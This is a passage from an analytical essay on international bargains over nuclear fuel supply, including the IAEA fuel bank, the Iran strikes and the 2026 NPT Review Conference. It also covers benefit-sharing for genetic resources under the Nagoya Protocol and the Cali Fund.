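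To buy from the bank, a state without nuclear weapons must have lost its supply because of exceptional circumstances and be unable to replace it on the market or through another government. It must have a full safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA must have concluded that the state has diverted no declared material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards problem with it. The buyer pays the market price in advance, so that the IAEA can replace what it sells. The buyer may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

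No state is known to have drawn on either reserve, but the reserves are a backup, and the commercial market has supplied fuel reliably to nearly everyone. A better test of their value is whether the guarantee persuaded any government to give up an enrichment plant it would otherwise have built, and there is no clear case of this.

### Why developing countries distrusted the offer

The IAEA's Board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstaining. Brazil and Argentina had enrichment programmes of their own, and South Africa was considering one. Many other developing countries had no such plans but did not want to give up the option for good.

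They were suspicious because in February 2004 President George W. Bush had proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. This would have permanently divided the treaty's members into makers and buyers of fuel. He paired the proposal with an offer of reliable fuel, so developing countries had grounds for seeing the offer as the first step towards a ban. To reassure them, the Board stated in its resolution on the bank that members would keep their right to develop their own production. The suppliers' group then tightened its rules in 2011 to require buyers of enrichment technology to meet a list of conditions, but it did not ban sales.

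The terms also gave buyers reason to worry. A government that fears a cut-off usually expects a political quarrel, which may well involve an accusation about safeguards. One unresolved safeguards case before the Board could then disqualify the country just when it needed fuel. India had learned at Tarapur how far a supplier could change the terms of a long contract, and the IAEA's attempt in the 1980s to agree principles of supply had failed. The bank also holds uranium in cylinders, but a power station needs finished fuel rods, which only a few companies can make for any given reactor, so a supplier could still stop the reactor by refusing to make them.

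The bank is a much better funded promise than Article IV, because the uranium exists and the donors have already paid. But it insures against a rare event and offers nothing to a government that wants its own enrichment industry or the option of building a bomb.

### India, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from full-scope safeguards, the condition for nuclear exports that NPT members had endorsed in 1995. The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia and pressed the group's 45 members until the last objectors gave way. India renewed its promise not to test and agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors, but it did not open the other eight or its weapons plants to them.

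The exemption restored much of what India had lost over Tarapur. In the agreement between the two countries, the United States promised to help India build a strategic reserve of fuel, and to bring together other friendly suppliers if deliveries stopped. President Bush told Congress that these commitments were political, and therefore weaker than the 1963 contract, but India could now also buy uranium from other countries such as Kazakhstan and Canada. Critics pointed out that imported uranium for power stations would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Supporters answered that India would never sign the treaty anyway, and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting the few already covered.

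Both points have merit, but the exemption damaged the bargain with everyone else. Preference in nuclear trade was one of the few advantages that members had gained over outsiders since 1992, and India now had most of it while keeping its weapons. An NPT member such as Brazil could reasonably ask what it had gained by renouncing nuclear weapons.

The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, accepted a binding duty not to enrich or reprocess on its territory in a 2009 agreement with the United States. That December, a South Korean consortium won a contract of about $20 billion to build four reactors at Barakah. All four were in operation by September 2024 and can supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The Emirates therefore did receive a large civilian nuclear industry after renouncing the sensitive technology, although they paid for it. The United States also promised them terms no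 less favourable than those of any other state without nuclear weapons in the Middle East, and they may ask to renegotiate if it breaks that promise.

Saudi Arabia is the neighbour most likely to test the clause. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that the kingdom would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb, and in January 2025 its energy minister said it planned to enrich uranium and sell it. In November 2025 the Saudi and American governments said they had finished negotiating a civil nuclear cooperation agreement, which American law requires the president to submit to Congress. If the terms do not rule out Saudi enrichment, the Emirates will have accepted a stricter limit than a neighbour that held out for better terms, which would give future buyers good reason to hold out too.

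### The attacks on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties. Iran answered the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked that morning, and the visit never took place. On 22 June American forces struck the nuclear complex at Isfahan and the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, where inspectors had been working until the war began.

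The IAEA last estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, as of 13 June 2025. That stock contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so further enrichment could yield material for about ten. No power station in Iran needs fuel of that grade. But days after the attacks began, Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

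A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and hit more nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that by November inspectors had visited only one nuclear facility, the Bushehr power station, in September. The Board had meanwhile referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In its November report, the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" but blamed its inability to rule out diversion on Iran's lack of cooperation.

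On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said inspectors would not enter the damaged plants until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The same report includes Grossi's earlier remark that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the plants.

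### Does accepting inspection protect a peaceful programme?

Iran's foreign ministry argues that it does not. Its spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said in October that Iran had belonged to the treaty since 1970 and fully met its obligations, yet had suffered military attack and the assassination of its scientists, according to *بقائی* (2026), published by the Russian state agency Sputnik. His account leaves out the Board's finding of June 2025 and two decades of disputes over undeclared work. The programme was under inspection when it was attacked, but Iran's government had not satisfied the inspectors.

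The claim still has force, because the attackers were not enforcing the treaty. Israel has never joined it, and the Security Council had not authorised a strike. The IAEA's rules allow its Board to report a breach to the Council, but they do not allow a member to bomb the plant. The Iranian case also has a precedent. In 1981 Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq that was under safeguards, although the agency had not accused Iraq of any breach.

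The treaty never promised physical protection, though the 1995 Principles said that attacks on peaceful facilities raised serious concerns under international law. Inspection lets a government show that its programme is peaceful, but this helps only if other governments wait for the inspectors' findings, and in June 2025 two did not. A country considering enrichment can now expect that accepting inspection will not by itself keep its plant safe, and that the inspectors' reports could help an attacker choose targets.

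The attacks also weakened the inspections. Before June 2025 the agency could state the size of Iran's most dangerous uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram, but seventeen months later it could not confirm where that uranium was. Any security gained by damaging the centrifuges has to be weighed against that loss.

### Iran's place in the treaty

Calls to leave the NPT spread in Iranian politics in autumn 2026. In September, 32 former officials demanded immediate withdrawal, and in October a member of parliament said ten withdrawal bills were under review. On 1 November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said Iran could withdraw if the fighting resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). Another member of parliament, Abolfazl Zohrevand, argued that Iran was already out of the treaty because of the strikes, according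 to TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*.

But on 23 November Baghaei said that Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). Article X requires three months' notice, so Iran would have remained bound until late February 2027 even if it had given notice the next day.

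Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, argued in the journal *Middle East Policy* that Iran should stay in the treaty. Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است* summarises his argument. He calls the non-proliferation regime's double standards old and serious, but argues that if Iran left to build a bomb, it would invite attack before it had a working deterrent and lose valuable legal and diplomatic protection. His reasons mostly concern Iran's security rather than access to peaceful technology, and the help promised in Article IV seems to do almost nothing to keep Iran in the treaty. Tehran can use the threat of withdrawal to bargain, so parliamentary bills are weaker evidence of its intentions than a formal notice would be.

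### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, after the conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. Peaceful uses are usually the least contested part of the treaty, but this time delegates expected trouble there too. Before the conference, Sanaa Alvira, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), warned that the attacks on Iran raised doubts about supplier states whose actions undermined the right in Article IV. VCDNP's *Why the Promise of Pillar 3 is on Shaky Ground* adds that the United States opposed linking peaceful uses to climate change, gender and the UN's development goals. Poorer countries often cite those goals to justify nuclear medicine and farming projects.

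The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four versions of a final document. The last one kept a section on peaceful uses and general wording about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). To seek agreement, he removed references to the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia power station in Ukraine and a long passage on Iran's breaches and the attacks on its plants. One paragraph, which stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", remained in brackets because it was disputed.

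That sentence adds little to what Article II already requires of Iran. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran, while Iran refused the reference and objected to the loss of earlier wording that condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. On the last day Viet decided there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. The American delegate said that Iran had held the members hostage, and Iran's delegate accused the United States and its allies of breaking their own duty to disarm.

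The Americans then proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving the review process. Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House. The institute judges the Iran conflict the main cause of the failure but thinks the conference might have failed without it. The five recognised nuclear powers had removed calls to begin disarmament talks from the draft, and disputes over North Korea and Ukraine were still open. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) also argues that blaming the Iran paragraph hides the draft's own shortcomings. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) draws the narrower lesson that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes.

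Chatham House's comparison with 1985 suggests that the attacks alone do not explain the failure. Israel had bombed the Iraqi reactor four years before the 1985 meeting, but the members still agreed a document because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted one. In 2026 one of the attackers was a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and the leading nuclear powers were not cooperating to save the text.

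After the conference, experts said the treaty would continue with diminished legitimacy, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). In Buchanan and Keohane's terms, the failure most clearly damaged the treaty's perceived legitimacy, since its members' legal duties did not change. The treaty's actual right to bind them depends more on whether the powerful members keep their side of the bargain, and on that point the removal of the disarmament wording is a worse sign than the lack of a document.

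In November, Khotcholava (2026) found in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that the members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Peaceful uses had been a smaller issue in 1995. The members are due to hold their next review conference in 2031, 21 years after they last agreed a final document.

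## 1992 to 2026: payment for genetic resources under the Nagoya Protocol

Under the NPT, the states that had the technology set the limits and promised help to the states that accepted them. In the bargain over genetic resources, the states that set the limits are mostly poorer countries with many species. They control plants, animals and microbes that foreign drug, seed and cosmetics companies may want, and they withhold access until a company promises a share of its gains. The limits are meant to make users pay rather than to guard against a danger, and governments hoped the payments would also give people a reason to keep forests standing.

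The two sides also carry out their parts of the deal at different times. A nuclear fuel supplier can stop deliveries if it objects to a customer's conduct, as the United States did at Tarapur, but a country that has handed over a plant sample cannot take back what a laboratory has learned from it. Any profit will probably come ten or fifteen years later, in another country, so the provider depends on the user's own government to enforce the deal.

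### The Convention on Biological Diversity

In 1983 members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a non-binding undertaking that called plant genetic resources a heritage of mankind, open to all. Developing countries found that they gave much more free access than they received. A company could collect a wild relative of a crop for nothing, breed from it, and sell a legally protected variety back to the country the plant came from.

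The Convention on Biological Diversity reversed the principle. It opened for signature at the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992 and came into force in December 1993. Its aims are to conserve biological diversity, use it sustainably, and share fairly the benefits of using genetic resources. It has 196 parties. The United States, which has the world's largest drug industry, signed it in 1993 but never ratified it.

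Article 15 of the Convention recognises states' sovereignty over their natural resources, so "the authority to determine access to genetic resources rests with the national governments". Users need the providing country's prior informed consent, unless it decides otherwise, and must reach mutually agreed terms with it. In return, providing countries must try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses. Every party must also take measures, "as appropriate", aimed at sharing research results and commercial gains with the providing country. The Convention defines genetic resources as material that contains functional units of heredity, and the word "material" later caused a long argument.

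Article 15 is as vague about amounts as Article IV of the NPT, but it lets the weaker party withhold access to its genetic resources. Its weakness was enforcement against users in other countries. The Philippines, the Andean countries and Costa Rica all made access rules in the 1990s, but their courts had no power over a company in Frankfurt working on a sample taken out of Peru without permission, and no German law stopped the company either.

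In 2002 a group of species-rich countries, including Brazil, India and Kenya, began pressing together for an international solution. Governments were still negotiating one when more than 7,000 delegates met in Nagoya, Japan, in October 2010, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 18–29 October 2010* (2010). They adopted the Nagoya Protocol on the last night of the meeting. It came into force on 12 October 2014, and its parties opened their first meeting in South Korea the next day.

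### One plant sample under the Protocol

Suppose a Belgian cosmetics company hears that people in a Kenyan valley use the leaves of a shrub to soothe burns, and wants to test an extract. It first has to find out whether Kenya requires permission. The Protocol set up a website for this, the Access and Benefit-Sharing Clearing-House, where governments post their laws and contacts. Kenya requires permission, whereas Germany, for example, lets anyone collect wild genetic material without this kind of consent.

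The company then applies to the Kenyan authority, explaining what it wants to collect, where, and why. The authority may refuse. Its agreement is called prior informed consent. Under the Protocol, states are also supposed to involve indigenous and local communities who have rights over a resource or hold traditional knowledge about it, so the people of the valley should have a say.

The two sides then negotiate the mutually agreed terms, which are an ordinary contract. It might include a fee per sample, a payment when the extract enters trials, a royalty of 1 per cent of sales, and training for Kenyan chemists. It should also settle whether the company may pass the leaves to someone else, and what happens if a university project turns commercial. An annex to the Protocol lists possible benefits but sets no rates.

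Kenya records the permit on the website, and the entry becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The certificate names the issuing authority, the provider, the user and the subject matter, and confirms that consent was given and terms were agreed. It does not have to include the terms, and governments may leave out confidential details.

The last stage takes place in Belgium. Each party to the protocol must have one or more checkpoints, which are offices that collect information about the use of genetic resources on its territory. Under a European Union regulation of 2014, the company must exercise due diligence and keep its papers for twenty years after it stops using the sample. It must file a declaration if it receives a research grant for the work, and another at the final stage of developing a product. If it lacks a valid permit, it must obtain one or stop using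 the sample. The officials check that Kenya agreed to the research. If the company later breaches the contract by failing to pay the royalty, Kenya would have to sue, perhaps in Brussels.

Many samples never enter this system. The EU rules cover only samples that users obtained after the Protocol came into force in October 2014, which leaves out the huge stocks that botanic gardens and companies already held. The United States has no checkpoint. In May 2024 members of the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted a treaty that would require patent applicants to disclose where genetic resources came from but not to share any money.

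### Certificates and money

The Protocol has more than 140 parties. India issued the first certificate in October 2015, for a University of Kent researcher who wanted to study the medicinal knowledge of the Siddi community in Gujarat. Ten years later, India's government put the world total at 6,311, of which India had issued 3,561. France came second with 964, followed by Spain with 320, Argentina with 257, Panama with 156 and Kenya with 144. These six countries had issued about 86 per cent of the certificates, and only 34 countries had issued any.

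A low count does not always mean a country gives little access. Brazil runs its own online register, and some countries issue permits without posting them. But most of the Protocol's parties have not shown that they can complete even the paperwork.

The money is much harder to trace. No international body publishes a total of what users have paid. India is again among the more open countries, and its National Biodiversity Authority says it has released more than a billion rupees, about $11 million, from a single tree species, the red sanders. Its dark red wood is used for furniture and musical instruments, and sellers owe a share of the price under Indian law. The sum is significant for foresters and farmers in southern India, but it comes from selling timber and did not depend on any discovery about the tree's genes.

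Most of the rest is in confidential contracts. Companies don't want competitors to know what they pay, and a government that accepted a low price may not want its voters to know. A researcher can often learn that an agreement exists but not the royalty rate, whether a product reached the market, or whether anyone paid. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, which includes famous successes and public scandals but probably few of the small agreements that ended quietly without a product.

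### Merck and INBio

In 1991, before the Convention, the American drug company Merck and INBio, a private, non-profit biodiversity institute in Costa Rica, signed the agreement that made bioprospecting famous. INBio would supply extracts from plants, insects and microbes for about two years. Merck would pay $1 million, provide equipment worth about $135,000, and pay a royalty on any drug that resulted. INBio promised 10 per cent of the initial payment and half of any royalties to conservation in national parks.

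The two sides kept the royalty rate secret, but outsiders guessed it was between 1 and 3 per cent. At 2 per cent, a drug with sales of $500 million a year would have earned $10 million a year in royalties, half of it for the parks. Merck and INBio renewed the agreement several times in the 1990s, but it led to no drug, so Merck never owed a royalty.

INBio gained equipment, trained staff and a reputation that helped it win other contracts. Costa Rica had also received its money at the start, which turned out to be wise. But the million dollars was roughly Merck's sales in an average hour of 1991, and it could not support an institute for long. INBio ran into financial trouble and in the 2010s handed its collections to the state.

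### Hoodia and teff

Hoodia is a succulent plant of southern Africa that San hunters chewed to dull hunger and thirst. South Africa's state research council, the CSIR, isolated the active ingredient and patented its use as an appetite suppressant in the 1990s. It licensed the patent to Phytopharm, a small British company, which made a deal with Pfizer worth up to $32 million. Nobody consulted the San, who learned of the patent from journalists and campaigners in 2001.

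After protests, the CSIR and the San signed an agreement in March 2003. The San would receive 8 per cent of the payments the CSIR got as development reached agreed stages, and 6 per cent of the CSIR's royalties. Because these were shares of the CSIR's income, the San would receive only a small part of what the drug might earn. If Phytopharm had paid the CSIR royalties of 3 per cent of sales, the San would have received 18 cents for every $100 of sales.

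Pfizer withdrew in 2003. Unilever took over the project, hoping to put hoodia into diet foods, and abandoned it in 2008 after doubts about safety and effectiveness. The San had received less than 600,000 rand, under $100,000. The agreement gave them belated recognition that the knowledge was theirs but did not protect them if the product failed.

Ethiopia had a similar experience with teff, the grain used in its flatbread. In 2005 it gave a Dutch company access to teff varieties in exchange for royalties, a share of profits and a contribution to a local fund. Lawyers praised the contract as a model. By the time the company went bankrupt in 2009, Ethiopia had received €4,000. The people behind the company moved a Dutch patent on teff flour to other companies, which Ethiopia's contract did not bind. A Dutch court declared the patent invalid in 2018.

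### Rooibos

The South African agreement on rooibos, a shrub whose leaves make a caffeine-free tea, has paid much more. The San and the Khoi, another indigenous people of the region, claimed in 2010 that the industry was based on their ancestors' knowledge. A government study in 2014 found no evidence to refute the claim. After years of argument, the San and Khoi councils and the industry reached an agreement, which the government launched in November 2019. Processors pay a levy of 1.5 per cent of the price farmers receive for the raw tea, and the two peoples split the levy equally.

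The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand (about $700,000), which implies a crop worth a little over 800 million rand. The payment was more than twenty times what the San had received from hoodia, and it came within three years of the signing.

Unlike hoodia, rooibos was already sold as a tea, so nobody had to wait for clinical trials, and officials could calculate the levy from sales figures that the industry already collected. The agreement also covered all processors, so none of them lost business to a rival by paying. Its weakness is that the levy is based on the farm-gate price, which is only a small part of what shoppers pay for tea. When that price falls, the communities' income falls too.

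### Why one more sample is worth so little

Provider states entered the bargain expecting large sums, partly because some famous drugs come from plants. They overlooked how easily a company can replace one sample with another. Suppose each of 10,000 species has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a chemical that would become a particular drug worth $1 billion. The company needs to find the chemical only once, so permission to test one more species adds value only if that species has it and the other 9,999 do not. The chance that the others all lack it is 0.999 to the power of 9,999, or about 1 in 22,000. The permission is then worth $1 billion divided by 1,000 and by 22,000, or about $45. If the company had only ten species to choose from, the same permission would be worth about $990,000.

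David Simpson, Roger Sedjo and John Reid made this argument with real data in a 1996 article. They estimated that, even on generous assumptions, drug companies would pay only about $20 to keep a hectare of western Ecuador, one of the richest places on earth for plants, available for prospecting. Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small replied in 2000 that companies don't search at random. They calculated that the best hectares could be worth about $9,000 each when earlier knowledge points to promising species. Their reply also supports the San's case, because the CSIR used the San's knowledge to choose which plant to test.

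Some economists, notably Joseph Vogel, therefore proposed that provider countries act as a cartel and charge a common royalty, as the nuclear exporters had agreed on common conditions in London. The species-rich countries formed a negotiating group but never set a common price. Each country has had reason to undercut the others, and a company that dislikes Peru's terms can often find a related plant in Bolivia or in a botanic garden.

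### What the rules cost researchers

Most people who collect biological samples, for example to name beetles or track a crop disease, never expect to make money from them. *When the Cure Kills*, a 2018 article in *Science* by the Indian entomologist K. Divakaran Prathapan and colleagues, argued that national laws under the Convention had made such work much harder. It had 172 co-signatories from 35 countries. According to the article, governments that feared biopiracy, the taking of biological resources or knowledge without consent, treated taxonomists as possible thieves, and scientists struggled to exchange specimens across borders while species disappeared undescribed. The article called for an addition to the Convention that would protect research and conservation.

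Prosecutions made the fear reasonable. In 2008 an Indian court convicted two Czech entomologists of collecting insects near Darjeeling without permits, and sentenced one of them to three years in prison. But *When the Cure Kills* relies mainly on examples and its signatories' experience. It does not measure how much research stopped, or separate the effects of benefit-sharing rules from those of ordinary wildlife laws and slow officials.

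In *Rethink the Expansion of Access and Benefit Sharing*, published in *Science* in 2020, Sarah Laird, Rachel Wynberg and colleagues argued more broadly that a system built on separate deals had produced few monetary benefits and heavy administrative costs, and fitted badly with modern research, which uses many samples and shared data. They urged governments to reconsider the model before extending it to sequence data, the high seas and other new areas. Their criticism is harder to attribute to scientists' impatience, because several of them had spent their careers on fair treatment of provider countries and communities, and Wynberg had written extensively on the hoodia case. Their evidence also comes from cases and long observation, but the payments from the Merck, hoodia and teff deals are consistent with their argument.

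Provider states have responded partly by changing their laws or citing existing ones. The Protocol requires parties to create conditions that encourage research, including simpler access for non-commercial work, and India's act of 2002 already exempted collaborative projects that its government had approved. Brazil went further in 2015 by replacing most prior authorisations with online registration, so a Brazilian researcher can now start work without negotiating a contract for every plant. It also set the payment at 1 per cent of net revenue from a finished product, which an agreement with an industry can reduce to 0.1 per cent.

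They also argue that the trouble began with the users. If companies had shared benefits, and governments in rich countries had enforced the duty to do so, providers would have less reason to guard every specimen. In the talks on a new global plan for nature, African negotiators therefore proposed a charge of 1 per cent on the retail price of products that use genetic resources. This argument does not help a taxonomist waiting for a permit, but abolishing permits alone would not satisfy providers, because they would lose their only bargaining tool with no guarantee of payment.

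### When a company no longer needs the plant

A gene is a sequence made up of four kinds of chemical units, so a laboratory that has read one can store it as a text file. Another laboratory can download the file, order a manufactured copy of the gene, and insert it into bacteria or yeast. Jay Keasling's group in California did this in 2003 with a gene from sweet wormwood, the Chinese plant that yields the malaria drug artemisinin, as a step towards making the drug's ingredients in microbes. A company that works this way never handles the plant, so officials in the plant's country have no reason to issue a permit.

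Negotiators call such data digital sequence information. They have never agreed on a definition, as Licks Attorneys' *Digital Sequence Information, Benefit-sharing, And IP* (2026) points out, and some would include data on proteins and other molecules. Three linked databases in the United States, Europe and Japan hold most of the public sequences, and anyone can use them for free. They record 34 million downloads a year, but only 16 per cent of the sequences carry information on the country of origin, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). By comparison, governments issued about 6,300 certificates for physical samples in a decade.

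The parties to the Convention took up the question in December 2016. IISD, a research institute that follows the talks, reported that delegates disagreed over whether a sequence is equivalent to the genetic resource it comes from. Provider states said it was, because the sequence is often what the company wants and because anyone could otherwise avoid Article 15 by uploading the data first. Countries with large research industries pointed to the word "material" in the Convention and to the value of open data for everyone, including scientists in poor countries.

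Both sides had a good argument, but permits would not have worked whichever side was right. A company may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries to design one enzyme, and the legal work for a separate contract on each sequence would cost more than most enzymes earn. In 2022, at their fifteenth conference, the parties agreed in Montreal that users should share the benefits of sequence data through a collective system. The databases would stay free to access, and users would pay into a common fund.

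Agriculture already had a similar system. Under a treaty in force since 2004, plant breeders can obtain samples of 64 crops and forage plants on a standard contract, without separate negotiations. They must pay 0.77 per cent of sales if they market a product that others may not use for further breeding. The standard contract removed most of the paperwork, but payments were still small and slow to arrive. The first required payment, about $119,000 from a Dutch vegetable-seed company, came in 2018.

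### The Cali Fund

At the sixteenth conference, in Cali, Colombia, the parties settled the outline of the new system on 1 November 2024. It covers larger companies in sectors that use sequence data directly or indirectly, such as drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology and plant and animal breeding. A company is covered if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. It should pay 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Cali COP16 takeaways*. Half of the fund is for indigenous peoples and local communities.

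A company with sales of $10 billion and profits of $2 billion would owe $20 million under the profit rule or $10 million under the revenue rule. Neither rule requires officials to trace a sequence to a product or a country, the task that made permits unworkable. Researchers have proposed similar levies on AI companies.

But payment is voluntary. The decision says that companies "should" contribute, and it calls the rates indicative. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) noted these non-binding elements when the conference ended. A company also gets nothing new in exchange, because the databases are open to it whether or not it pays. Nuclear suppliers could refuse to ship fuel, and Kenya can refuse a permit for a shrub, but the Cali Fund has no access to withhold from companies that don't pay.

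The fund opened in February 2025 and aimed to raise about $1 billion a year. A June 2026 London School of Economics study identified 21,690 potential contributors in 100 countries and calculated that they could pay $3.65 billion a year, an average of about $168,000 each. Asianet Newsable reports another estimate of $929 million, which allows for companies that refuse to pay and companies that use little sequence data.

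Zero Carbon Analytics, a research group, calculated that the fifteen largest drug companies could have paid $756 million on their 2025 results, according to UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*. Their combined profits were about $161 billion, 1 per cent of which would have been $1.6 billion. The $756 million is evidently based on the revenue rule, so companies could afford the payment more easily than the headline rate suggests. They distributed $133 billion to shareholders that year, according to Domani's *Le multinazionali del farmaco guadagnano dalla biodiversità, ma non pagano per proteggerla*.

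Dwyer (2025) reported in *Revealed* that the fund was still empty five months after its launch, citing emails that showed companies hesitating. The first payment, $1,000, came in November 2025 from TierraViva AI, a small British firm, and the British government called it a "major milestone" in a press release, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. By October 2026 the British enzyme company Prozomix had added $5,000 and the Belgian firm E-Biom $1,085. On 10 November, more than twenty months after the launch, the total was $10,588 from five small companies, about a hundred-thousandth of one year's target.

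### Why the companies have not paid

Greenpeace's An Lambrechts attributes the small number of payers to corporate greed. According to Correio do Estado's *Brasil contribui para avanços das ações de proteção da biodiversidade*, she says large corporations did all they could in 2024 to keep the fund voluntary and then worked in 2026 to stop it functioning. She is a campaigner, but some of the lobbying is on the public record. According to Domani, the news site DeSmog reviewed 22 documents that 14 business organisations had submitted to the UN consultations, in which trade associations sought changes to the rules agreed in 2024.

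The international federation of drug manufacturers objects that the fund overlaps with existing laws and that not every medicine depends on sequence data, UA.News reports. The fund does overlap with existing laws, since a company that pays it may still owe 1 per cent of a product's revenue to Brazil, whose law covers genetic information as well as samples. The second objection is weaker, because it concerns how much a company should pay and does not explain why the largest companies have paid nothing. The drug companies Sanofi and GSK say they support the fund's goal, and GSK is waiting for more information before it decides whether to pay.

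A company that paid alone would also bear a cost that its competitors avoided. The rooibos levy dealt with this by covering a whole industry. Governments could similarly make contributions to the Cali Fund compulsory at home, or at least reward them. Few countries offer any incentive, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

In *Das Geschäft mit der DNA der Natur*, Schmidt reports that Jens Freitag, a member of a scientists' network on sequence data, told the German broadcaster ZDF that some companies are willing to pay but that too much about the fund is still unclear. These companies mostly want a certificate stating that their payment settles what they owe for using the data. The fund cannot settle this alone, because only Brazil can decide whether a receipt from a UN fund satisfies Brazilian law. Brazil has little reason to give up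 its own claim while the fund has almost nothing to distribute, but until Brazil gives it up, companies have little reason to pay in.

### What Yerevan decided

The parties held their seventeenth conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. It ended on the 31st after a closing session of nearly twelve hours, with all the major texts approved, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The main dispute throughout was over money. Developed countries had promised to provide at least $20 billion a year in public and other finance for nature in poorer countries by 2025, and had missed that target too.

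The conference reaffirmed the suggested rates for contributions to the Cali Fund and left several operating rules to the next conference, in Quito in 2028, according to *Cop17* in the Swedish trade magazine Miljö & Utveckling. The open questions include which companies should pay, how to calculate their contributions and how to hold the databases accountable. Nithin Ramakrishnan of the Third World Network, an advocacy group, told Asianet Newsable that the preparations had not given negotiators enough information for a final decision. Siva Thambisetty, a law scholar at the London School of Economics, said that much of the time between the conferences had gone into industry's concerns.

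Negotiators were considering the conference president's draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. It would set up a working group to report to the Quito conference, if someone funds it, and let the fund's steering committee issue annual certificates for now. It would not change national access laws, so a company with a certificate could still face a second claim. The draft also asks for a study of charges based on particular products and services. Such charges would answer the complaint that companies pay for medicines that use no sequence data, but someone would have to establish which products do use it, a task the Cali rules had avoided.

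The draft also includes a formula for sharing the money. Half would go to developing countries and economies in transition, with 20 per cent of that half divided equally, 10 per cent according to income and 70 per cent according to an index of biodiversity. The other half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities, nine-tenths of it to those in the same countries. If the fund held $150 million, the equal portion would be $15 million, or about $100,000 per country if 150 countries qualified. The steering committee could use the formula before 2028 only if the fund reached $150 million, about 14,000 times what it held in November.

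Campaigners were frustrated. A representative of the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet said that by deferring the key decisions to 2028, governments had in effect guaranteed an empty fund until then, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الدول المشاركة في «كوب17» تتعهد بإعادة جهود حماية الطبيعة إلى مسارها الصحيح*. Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India complained that almost 35 years after the Convention, companies were still not sharing benefits with the communities that look after much of the biodiversity those companies use, as Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity* reports. Her claim is almost literally true for sequence data, but too broad for physical resources, as the rooibos levy and India's payments show.

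## Ozone and pandemic influenza: duties that depended on payment

Unlike the Cali Fund, two other agreements gave the weaker side something to withhold. Developing countries agreed to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, under a treaty that made their compliance depend on money and technology from rich countries. Under the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules for pandemic influenza, a vaccine company that wants virus samples must first sign a contract to share some of what it makes from them.

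### The first terms of the Montreal Protocol

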